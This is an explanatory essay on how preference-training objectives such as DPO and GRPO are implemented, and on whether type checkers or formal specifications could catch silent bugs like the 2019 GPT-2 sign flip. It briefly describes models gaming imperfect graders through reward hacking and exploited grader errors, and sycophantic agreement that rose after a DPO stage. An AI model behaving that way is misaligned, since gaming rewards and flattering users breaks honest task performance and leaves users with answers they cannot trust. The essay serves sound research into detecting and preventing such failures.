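# Could typed or formally specified training objectives prevent alignment-relevant implementation bugs?

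## How does a preference become a training objective in code?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. People, or other AI models in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. To make answers like the better ones more likely, a program computes a number from the comparisons, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to raise or lower that number. If the code computes the wrong number, the model learns the wrong behaviour, usually without any crash. Type checkers, formal specifications and machine-checked proofs can rule out certain errors in ordinary software before it runs. How much they could help here depends on what the code has to compute.

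The objective is the number that training raises or lowers. An objective that training lowers is called a loss, and Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that programmers often turn an objective meant to be raised into a loss by adding a minus sign. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current practice as a combination of imitating example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning, often in a form called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO grew out of an older device, the reward model, and GRPO can use one.

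### The reward model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Code adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it represents a response's probability as a negative number such as −12.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used similar comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but their labellers picked the best of four responses instead of the better of two. The researchers first trained a reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that returns a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

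The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how judges choose. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

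When the two responses score equally, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. It falls to 0.127 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 lower.

Lambert writes the loss in one line of PyTorch, a common library for this work: `loss = -nn.functional.logsigmoid(rewards_chosen - rewards_rejected).mean()`. The line still runs if the minus sign is missing or the two names are swapped. A reviewer can't safely rely on the order of the names, because the literature also uses the equivalent form $\log(1+e^{r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)})$, in which the rejected score comes first.

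### Reward minus a penalty

Next, the model in training (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $D$ for the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$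 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this KL penalty, including that the reward model's scores are valid only for a limited range of text. The formula adds the reward and subtracts the penalty. Because of a flipped sign in their code, they once trained a GPT-2 model towards the text their labellers rated lowest.

### DPO, with one pair in numbers

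Reinforcement learning is expensive, since the policy has to keep writing new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided it with some algebra. The policy that maximises $J$ is known to have the form

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$, and the reward-model loss needs only the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

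$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

Take one pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −12 | −15 |
| Reference | −13 | −14 |
| Policy minus reference | +1 | −1 |

The bracket comes to 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. If the code swaps the two responses, the margin becomes −0.2 and the loss becomes 0.798. A DPO run normally starts with the policy identical to its reference, which gives a loss of 0.693 on every pair. Both losses are within about 0.1 of that starting value, so neither would stand out in a log.

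The size of $\beta$ is also an unreliable clue, because its meaning varies between papers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reports $\beta = 5$ but averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the original DPO method sums them. For two responses of fifty tokens each, this produces the same loss as summing with $\beta = 0.1$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports $\beta$ as the reciprocal of the coefficient passed to OpenAI's DPO service, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger pressure from the preferences, the reverse of the usual convention.

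### GRPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, returns to sampling. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and a grader gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The grader may be a reward model. It may also be a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, draws the line between preference tuning and newer methods at just that point. Each response's advantage is its standing within its group:

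$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others 0, the advantages are 1.73 and three times −0.58. Training then raises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{mean}(J_1,\dots,J_G)\big], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)$$

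where $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $t$ counts through them. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which together with the minimum takes away the gain from moving far in one go. The last term, $k_{i,t}$, estimates the KL penalty token by token, and programmers have several estimators to choose from.

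### Three gaps

Things can go wrong between intention and formula, between formula and code, and between the code and the run that takes place.

A specification error is a mismatch between intention and formula, and flawless code does not prevent it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 preference pairs, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Another example is the open model OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after its DPO stage. For 125,000 of the pairs in that stage, "chosen"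 meant only that a large model had written the response, and "rejected" that a small one had.

An implementation bug is a difference between the formula and what the code computes. Some of these bugs originate in the formula itself. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" in the advantage; PyTorch by default divides by $G-1$ where a textbook might divide by $G$, which changes the 1.73 above to 1.5. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, offers a setting that removes the division by std. *DeepSeek-R1* prints GRPO with one ratio per response and no average over tokens. The appendix of the DPO paper prints the loss once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, although the PyTorch code a few pages later has them right, and Ziegler and colleagues printed their reward-model loss without its minus sign. A programmer who copied either formula exactly could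 train a model to do the opposite of what was intended.

Other bugs are introduced in the code itself. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) names three training libraries that averaged token losses incorrectly. A coding mistake can also produce a loss that is well-formed but not the intended one. Many such losses are possible: Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, put the number of definable variations on the DPO loss at up to 4.3 billion.

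The code for the loss can be correct while the machines compute something else. Large runs spread the work over many processors. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for checking such runs and covers 11 known silent bugs in two libraries for distributed training, plus three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. In a classic case, the step that should add up the processors' partial results is missing, so training continues with a partial sum. Lambert describes another problem, in which the software that writes the responses may hold different weights from the software that trains on them because of delays in copying.

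Only some of these bugs affect alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. A bug is alignment-relevant if it changes which behaviour training rewards or how well people can oversee the model, and not just speed or test scores. The swapped pair clearly qualifies. Dividing by $G-1$ hardly matters for alignment, because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor when groups are of equal size.

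### Why the loss gives no warning

An optimizer lowers whatever number the code returns. Suppose the swapped code from the worked example trains until the policy's log-probabilities are −14 for the chosen response and −13 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the rejected response the higher probability, but the swapped code computes a margin of +0.2, and the loss has fallen from 0.798 to 0.598, the same loss that correct code gave for a healthy policy. If the swap happened earlier, when the data loader labeled the responses, any accuracy measured with those labels improves too. Some teams also choose their final model by its loss. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which used DPO in TRL, reports keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. With swapped labels, that rule would tend to select the model that had most strongly learned the reversed preferences.

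With GRPO the loss carries even less information. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio $w_{i,t}$ is 1 and the advantages in each group average to zero, so only the KL term is left. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried about this, and a reply multiplied the logged KL of 0.00055 by a $\beta$ of 0.04 to get about 0.000022, almost the loss in the user's log. A forum reply is weak evidence, but the arithmetic follows from the formula. The gradient was not zero, and the model was learning.

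*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL's GRPO code. Under one setting, a correction to the KL term needed a separate ratio for each token, but the code used an average over the whole response. The loss still fell as usual. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, and nobody knows how many runs it affected. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have exposed the bug without an outside specification. The paper also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a possible check, but the auditor would need the correct formula too.

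Some silent bugs are easy to find. Anyone who reads a few answers from a fully inverted model should notice the problem. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which the reward curve alone would not have shown. Subtler errors in a penalty term have much less visible effects.

### Types, semantics, specifications and proofs

Consider a function from ordinary software, `average(total, count)`, which divides a total by a count.

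A *static type* is a label, such as "number" or "text", for a value in the source code. A type checker reads these labels before the program runs. It rejects `divide("twelve", 4)` because "twelve" is text. But if a programmer writes `divide(4, 12)` when they meant `divide(12, 4)`, the checker accepts it because both arguments are numbers.

The *semantics* of a program is a mathematical definition of what it computes, regardless of how the code is written or how fast it runs. The semantics of `average` is the function that divides a total by a count and is undefined when the count is zero.

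A *formal specification* is a precise statement of what code must do. People can test the code against it or prove that the code meets it. A specification for `average` would be that the result times the count equals the total for every count above zero.

A *proof* shows that the code meets its specification on every permitted input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks each step of the proof. It would not accept a proof of this specification for ordinary computer arithmetic, because rounding can break the equality.

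These tools mostly address the gap between formula and code. If chosen and rejected responses had separate types, a type checker could reject code that swapped them. Named tensors apply the same idea to the shape of the data by identifying the axes of an array by names, such as "batch" and "token", instead of by position. The semantics of probabilistic programs, which draw random samples as a policy does, is relevant to whether the code computes the gradient of the objective in the formula.

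The tools can do little against a specification error, although writing a formal specification forces developers to commit to a formula that others can dispute. A proof about a bad objective shows only that the code computes that objective correctly. A tool that reads only the loss's source code cannot detect stale weights or a missing sum between processors, so errors that arise between the code and the run call for checks on the run itself, such as those *TTrace* performs.

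## What kinds of error occur in objective code, and how often?

A type checker can't detect a swapped pair of responses unless the code marks which response is which. Every other tool also needs specific information, so the table below sorts errors by the information needed to detect them.

| Kind of error | Example | What a tool would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and direction | The code adds the KL penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it | Whether training should raise or lower each number |
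| Confusion of quantities | The code uses a probability where the formula has its logarithm, or the chosen response where it has the rejected one | What each number stands for |
| Axis, mask and aggregation | The code averages over all tokens in a batch where the formula averages within each response first | Which axis is which, and which tokens count |
| Wrong gradient estimator | The code estimates the KL penalty correctly, but its derivative is not the gradient of that penalty | How the random samples depend on the model's weights |
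| Text reaching the wrong grader | A grader meant to see only the answer also reads the chain of thought, the reasoning written before it | Where each piece of text came from |
| Data and tokenisation | The training code formats conversations differently from the model's official template | The official format |
| Training and generation engines | The program that writes responses and the program that trains on them give the same token different probabilities | What both programs compute when they run |
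| Correct program, wrong objective | The code faithfully rewards whichever response a larger model wrote | What the developers wanted |

Different kinds of error can have the same effect. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses and giving $\beta$ the wrong sign both turn the DPO margin $z$ into $-z$, so the resulting loss is identical, but a tool would need different information to find each cause. Omitting the minus sign in front of the logarithm is easier to spot because the loss becomes $\log\sigma(z)$, which is always negative, while the correct loss is never negative.

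Errors of the same kind can also do very different amounts of harm. Swapping the responses teaches the model the reverse of the preferences. Using probabilities instead of log-probabilities wastes a run without teaching bad behaviour. In the DPO pair worked through earlier, the policy's −12 becomes $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006, and the other three values are similarly tiny. The margin drops from 0.2 to about 0.0000004, so the loss stays at 0.693 and the model barely learns.

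Mistakes with array axes often cause a crash because the shapes no longer match, but they can go unnoticed when the sizes happen to agree. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs, which found one such mistake. When a training framework loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of one weight matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell.

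*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for programming neural networks and proving facts about them in Lean. It lists similar everyday mistakes, including wrong masks, wrong padding and unintended broadcasting, where a library automatically stretches arrays of different shapes to combine them.

A faulty grader is harder to place in the table. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks mathematical answers but accepts the first number in the response. This is an implementation bug if the written objective is "reward 1 for a correct answer", but a specification error if the objective is "the grader's output", because the loss code is then correct. A tool that reads only the loss code treats the grader's output as the objective, since it has no access to what the reward is meant to represent.

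### Counts from before language-model training

Before preference training became common, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) studied bugs in deep-learning programs that used Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano or Torch. For *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, they manually reviewed 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts containing code and 500 GitHub commits with "fix" in the title. They found 415 bugs in the posts and 555 in the commits.

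More than 66% of the Stack Overflow bugs caused a crash. Another 12% caused "incorrect functionality", meaning the program misbehaved without an error or warning. Others let the program run but left the model with poor accuracy. The shares depended heavily on the source. In the GitHub sample, incorrect functionality accounted for 59% of Theano bugs and 42% of Torch bugs, but none in Keras or TensorFlow.

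The study also attributes 30% of the Theano bugs on Stack Overflow, 15% of the TensorFlow bugs and 8% of the Keras bugs to missing type checks. This is early evidence that type checkers would help in general, but it is less encouraging for objective code. These bugs mostly passed the wrong kind of value to a library function, and their main effect was a crash, so a type checker would have saved programmers time on errors they would have noticed anyway.

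For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 Stack Overflow discussions, GitHub issues, proposed changes and commits, and found 149 that described a relevant fault. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, which yielded 226 more fault reports. A separate survey of 21 developers supported the resulting list. For 13 of its 15 fault categories, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault.

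Fault counts differed considerably between the written records and the interviews. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the records and 5 times in the interviews, while wrong labels in the training data came up once in the records and 12 times in the interviews. The interviews supplied four times as many reports of training faults overall, a category that includes mistakes in calculating a loss function. The researchers had expected this, because a Stack Overflow post or GitHub issue can't usually solve such problems.

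### Counts from language-model training

The closest recent equivalent is *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 308 bugs in three frameworks that spread the training of large models over many processors: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. The bugs came from closed GitHub issues that were labelled "bug" and linked to an accepted fix. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures.

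A few of these bugs did affect reinforcement learning, including one that made a data loader in Colossal-AI keep supplying the same prompts. But the researchers sorted causes into categories such as "API misuse" and "incorrect implementation", which are too broad to distinguish errors in the objective from other errors. Their finding that 48% of the fixes changed no more than ten lines is relevant to prevention, because it means a bug's cause can be small even when it is hard to find.

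No comparable count seems to exist for TRL, verl or OpenRLHF, three libraries for preference training and reinforcement learning, and the available evidence is more piecemeal.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. They mainly studied how reported scores are produced, but they also found a difference that affects training. If a reward function raises an error, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while TRL's GRPO code marks a missing reward as "not a number". Under the GRPO formula, a zero in a group whose other three responses earned 1 gives an advantage of −1.73, so training would push the model away from an ungraded response. It is debatable whether this is an implementation bug, because the formula doesn't cover graders that fail.

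Verma's collection of post-training failures shows more of the variety, with chapters on extracting answers for the reward, masking, loss aggregation, KL estimators and differences between the trainer's and the sampler's token probabilities. One practitioner, working with one or a few processors at a time, therefore had failures in at least four of the areas in the table. The book is organised around runs that broke, so it can't show how common any of these failures is.

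Wen and colleagues come closer to a systematic search. They checked five newly released models in three training frameworks, 13 combinations in all, rather than waiting for reports. Each check compared one part of training with a reference that the code under test had not produced, such as the official model files or a separate calculation. They found 61 problems, counting each cause once per framework, and 32 were silent.

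| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers failed when split between processors, packed or run with other low-level code | 14 | 6 |
| Failures depended on sequence length | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates went missing or were wrong | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 |
| Conversion changed the model's files | 10 | 5 |
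| Jobs on several machines hung or did not start | 4 | 0 |

The largest group of silent faults involved tokens and masks. In one, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned to stop. The table contains few other errors in the objective itself, partly because the researchers' loss check covers ordinary imitation training, where the correct loss is an average over the tokens the model should reproduce. The check doesn't test DPO or GRPO losses, so the study can't show how often those contain a flipped sign or a swapped pair.

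Most silent errors in two other collections were also outside the model's own code. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing a model before training, examined 18 silent errors published by the developers of TrainCheck, another checking tool. A model tester could not detect 15 of them because they were in places such as the training loop, data loading or communication between processors.

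*Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that generate text from trained models. Errors in the programs' general logic made up 30.6%, and errors in specialised low-level routines another 24.5%. About 19.4% came purely from rounding, and a proof that treats the numbers as exact would miss all of these.

### Why issue trackers miss silent errors

A bug appears in a count like that of Yu and colleagues only if someone notices that something is wrong, traces it to the code, reports it in public and gets a fix accepted. A crash is easy to notice and usually produces an error message that helps trace the cause. The only sign of a silent error in an objective may be a model that is slightly worse than expected.

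Developers can blame a slightly worse model on the data, the learning rate or bad luck. Wen and colleagues cite a finding that identical training runs, with the same random seeds, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Developers could easily mistake a bug with a smaller effect than that for noise. Loss and gradient curves may not reveal it either. *TTrace* reports that both can look much the same in runs with silent bugs as in correct ones.

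The sampling rules then remove more cases. Humbatova and colleagues accepted only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, which leaves out any bug that nobody explained. Yu and colleagues required a label and a linked fix, and their rule produced just nine bugs from Megatron-LM. Yet Wen and colleagues traced 27 of their 61 problems to software that the frameworks depend on, most of it Megatron-LM or the code connecting new models to it. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) also criticizes studies based on issues and posts for missing silent configuration failures, and it adds interviews with 11 users and eight framework developers. Bugs in a company's private training code never reach a public tracker.

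Even a moderate difference in how often crashes and silent bugs are reported could distort the figures considerably. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3% produced wrong results without a crash. If a crash were four times as likely as a silent bug to end up in such a sample, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the true silent share would be about 56%. That is not far from the 32 out of 61 (52%) that Wen and colleagues found by searching.

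The agreement proves little, because the two studies looked at different software. Newly released models probably have more undiscovered faults than mature code, and the 61 problems include failures that are not framework bugs in the usual sense. Some evidence also favours trackers. Of the 61 problems, 42 had been fixed or reported to the responsible project, and Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only eight of those. The other 19 had been neither fixed nor reported, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were silent.

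It seems reasonably clear that watching whole runs is a poor way to find silent errors. Checks on single parts of training were the first to find 29 of the 32, reading the code found another two, and full training runs found one. At least 16 of the silent errors were present in runs that passed the tests for stable training.

### The share that affects alignment

None of these studies measures what share of bugs is alignment-relevant. They record symptoms, such as a crash or a wrong output, and causes in the code. To judge whether a bug is alignment-relevant, someone would often have to retrain the model with the bug fixed and compare how the two versions behave.

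Bajaj reports that 53% of 36 public AI incidents were silent. Those incidents involved deployed systems, such as an airline chatbot that described a nonexistent refund policy, so the figure doesn't measure how often bugs in training code are silent.

A count of alignment-relevant bugs would still need a measure of severity. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, concludes that the result of training depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. A grader that rejects correct answers at random slows learning. A grader that accepts any program that prints the expected text may almost never be wrong at first, while the model is still trying to solve the problems. But once the model happens to print the expected text without solving the problem, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, and a rare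 error can become the main thing that training rewards.

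## Could a type checker catch a flipped sign or a swapped argument?

The best-documented sign error in preference training happened at OpenAI in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it did, then flipped the sign of the reward.

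According to Ziegler and colleagues, a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, but their bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even for innocuous passages. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

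They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line. This implies that labellers saw the output during training. In the version of the experiment that collected labels during training, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels came in. If the faulty run worked this way, each low rating made the reward model better at recognising explicit text, and the flipped sign then pushed the policy further towards producing it.

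### Why the text stayed fluent

The description is confusing at first, because flipping both signs in $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. But the paper also uses "reward" for the whole quantity that training raises, including the penalty. Flipping that quantity reverses both terms, and flipping the penalty once more restores its original sign:

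$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;\longrightarrow\; -r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;\longrightarrow\; -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Jai and Writer (2024) interpret the incident the same way in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video. They think the cause may have been a single deleted minus sign in code that the program used in two places, but they note that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

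The last objective has the same form as the correct one, with $-r$ in place of $r$. The policy that maximises it is therefore

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two continuations have the same reward, their exponential factors are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the policy as under the original GPT-2. The policy shifts towards low-scoring text, but among texts with equally low scores, it still gives higher probability to those that read like natural language.

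If the code had negated the whole objective just once, training would have raised $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The average of $-r$ is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL is convex, so the maximum lies at an extreme, where the policy always writes one particular response $y$. The KL divergence of such a policy from the reference is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and the objective becomes

$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

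The second term is largest for text that GPT-2 considers extremely unlikely. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so at each position at least one token has a probability of 1/50,257 or less. A continuation of 24 such tokens, the length used in this task, has $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ of at least 260. With $\beta = 0.1$, which the researchers used for one of their summarisation tasks, that adds at least 26 to the objective. Fluent text, at a typical 3 nats per token, would add about 7. The reward is unlikely to make up the difference, because the researchers scaled it to have a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's own text.

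| Quantity that training raises | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent text that labellers like |
| $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish |
| $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Gibberish |
| $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Fluent text that labellers rate worst |

Real training stops well short of these theoretical optima, but it seems to move toward them. Even with no penalty, the paper's samples include phrases such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a commenter who had accidentally negated training objectives many times reports that the system usually just failed to learn. The GPT-2 bug did more damage because its second flip kept the text readable.

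### Giving numbers different types

Ordinary type annotations would not have helped. For example, one function in verl takes per-token rewards, per-token estimates of future reward, and a mask. All three are annotated as `torch.Tensor`, PyTorch's general array type, and documented as having the same shape, so a programmer could swap the rewards and the estimates without failing a type or shape check. One setting, `gamma`, is also annotated as a tensor but documented as a float. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, so a wrong one can go unnoticed unless somebody runs a separate checker.

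A *nominal type* is distinct from any type with a different name, even when the computer stores their values the same way. A programmer can declare `Reward` and `Loss` as different types although both contain an ordinary number, and the checker will then reject a `Loss` passed to a function that takes a `Reward`.

The programming language F# has a related built-in feature called *units of measure*. Each number carries a unit, and the compiler tracks units through the arithmetic. It allows metres divided by seconds but not metres plus seconds. In preference training, KL is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so $\beta$ must be in reward points per nat. A compiler could then reject $r - \mathrm{KL}$, where the programmer forgot $\beta$. It could also distinguish nats per response from nats per token, which explains the two very different values of $\beta$ in DPO described earlier.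 But it would accept the flipped sign in $r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, because changing a sign doesn't change the unit.

A type checker can catch sign errors only if the types record whether training should raise or lower a number. In the scheme below, a `Reward` is a number to raise and a `Loss` is a number to lower. The KL penalty, already multiplied by $\beta$, is a `Loss`. A `Prob` is a probability, and a `LogProb` is its logarithm. `Chosen` holds the log-probabilities of the preferred response in a preference pair, and `Rejected` holds those of the other response.

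| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| −`Reward` | `Loss` |
| −`Loss` | `Reward` |
| `Reward` + `Reward` | `Reward` |
| `Loss` + `Loss` | `Loss` |
| `Reward` − `Loss` | `Reward` |
| `Loss` − `Reward` | `Loss` |
| `Reward` + `Loss`, `Reward` − `Reward` or `Loss` − `Loss` | Error |
| log of a `Prob` | `LogProb` |
| exp of a `LogProb` | `Prob` |
| −`LogProb` | `Loss` |
| `Prob` + `LogProb` | Error |
| DPO loss of (`Chosen`, `Rejected`) | `Loss` |
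| DPO loss of (`Rejected`, `Chosen`) | Error |

The rule for −`LogProb` would catch the minus sign missing from the reward-model loss that Ziegler and colleagues printed, because code copied from their formula would return a `LogProb` where the training program expects a `Loss`.

The ban on `Reward` − `Reward` is inconvenient because GRPO legitimately subtracts a group's average reward from each reward. The programmer would have to write a separate function for that calculation, and the checker would have to accept that function without verifying its contents.

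In Python, the part of the scheme that matters for the GPT-2 bug looks like this:

```python
from __future__ import annotations
from dataclasses import dataclass
from torch import Tensor

@dataclass
class Loss:
    value: Tensor
    def __neg__(self) -> Reward:
        return Reward(-self.value)

@dataclass
class Reward:
    value: Tensor
    def __neg__(self) -> Loss:
        return Loss(-self.value)
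    def __sub__(self, penalty: Loss) -> Reward:
        return Reward(self.value - penalty.value)

def maximise(objective: Reward) -> None: ...

def step(r: Reward, kl: Loss) -> None:
    maximise(r - kl)       # accepted
    maximise(-(r - kl))    # rejected: this is a Loss
    maximise(-r - kl)      # rejected: Loss minus Loss
```

A type checker such as mypy, which is widely used for Python, checks the second call starting with the innermost expression. Subtracting a `Loss` from a `Reward` gives a `Reward`, and negating that gives a `Loss`. Since `maximise` accepts only a `Reward`, mypy reports an error at that line before training starts. The third call is the objective from the GPT-2 incident, and its check fails sooner, at the subtraction.

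Python leaves an easy way around this. Anyone can write `Reward(-r.value)`, which takes the number out, negates it and puts the old label back on. Haskell, a stricter language, can close that route:

```haskell
module Objective (Reward, Loss, toLoss, minus) where

newtype Reward = Reward Double
newtype Loss   = Loss Double

toLoss :: Reward -> Loss
toLoss (Reward r) = Loss (-r)

minus :: Reward -> Loss -> Reward
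minus (Reward r) (Loss k) = Reward (r - k)
```

The first line lets other files use the two types but not the constructors that wrap a bare number in them. In a full version, this file would also contain the function that runs the reward model, and code elsewhere could get a `Reward` only from this file's functions. A programmer who wrote `-r` in another file would get a compile error, because this file doesn't define a minus sign for rewards.

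### Testing the types on the incident

OpenAI never published the faulty lines, so the types can only be tested on versions of the bug that fit the company's description and on a few similar bugs.

| Mistake | Does the checker reject it? |
|---|---|
| The training script negates the finished objective | Yes |
| The training script maximises `-r - kl` | Yes |
| The training script passes a `Reward` to a function that minimises | Yes |
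| A call to the DPO loss swaps the chosen and rejected responses | Yes |
| The KL calculation swaps the policy and the reference model | Only if the types also name the model |
| A minus sign is missing inside the conversion from `Reward` to `Loss` | No |
| The code negates the reward model's score before labelling it a `Reward` | No |
| Someone sets $\beta$ to −0.1 | No |
| The negated reward passes through code without annotations | Usually not |
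| The data file had its "chosen" and "rejected" columns swapped before loading | No |

The checker catches mistakes in code that uses the types, but it can't verify that the types were defined correctly or attached to the right data. If a file lists the rejected responses under "chosen", the loader labels them `Chosen` and every later check passes. No type can correct that, because the preference data was already wrong when the program started.

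Swapping the policy and the reference model is easy to overlook because both supply a `LogProb`. The swap reverses the sign of the KL estimate. In DPO, it reverses the margin, which has the same effect on the loss as swapping the two responses. Separate types for the two models' log-probabilities would prevent both errors but would require more type labels.

Unannotated code is a weakness of *gradual typing*, which lets programmers add types to an existing program bit by bit. When mypy can't infer the type of a value, it gives it the type `Any`, which is compatible with every other type. An untyped library function can therefore return a reward negated, and mypy will still allow it to be passed to `maximise`.

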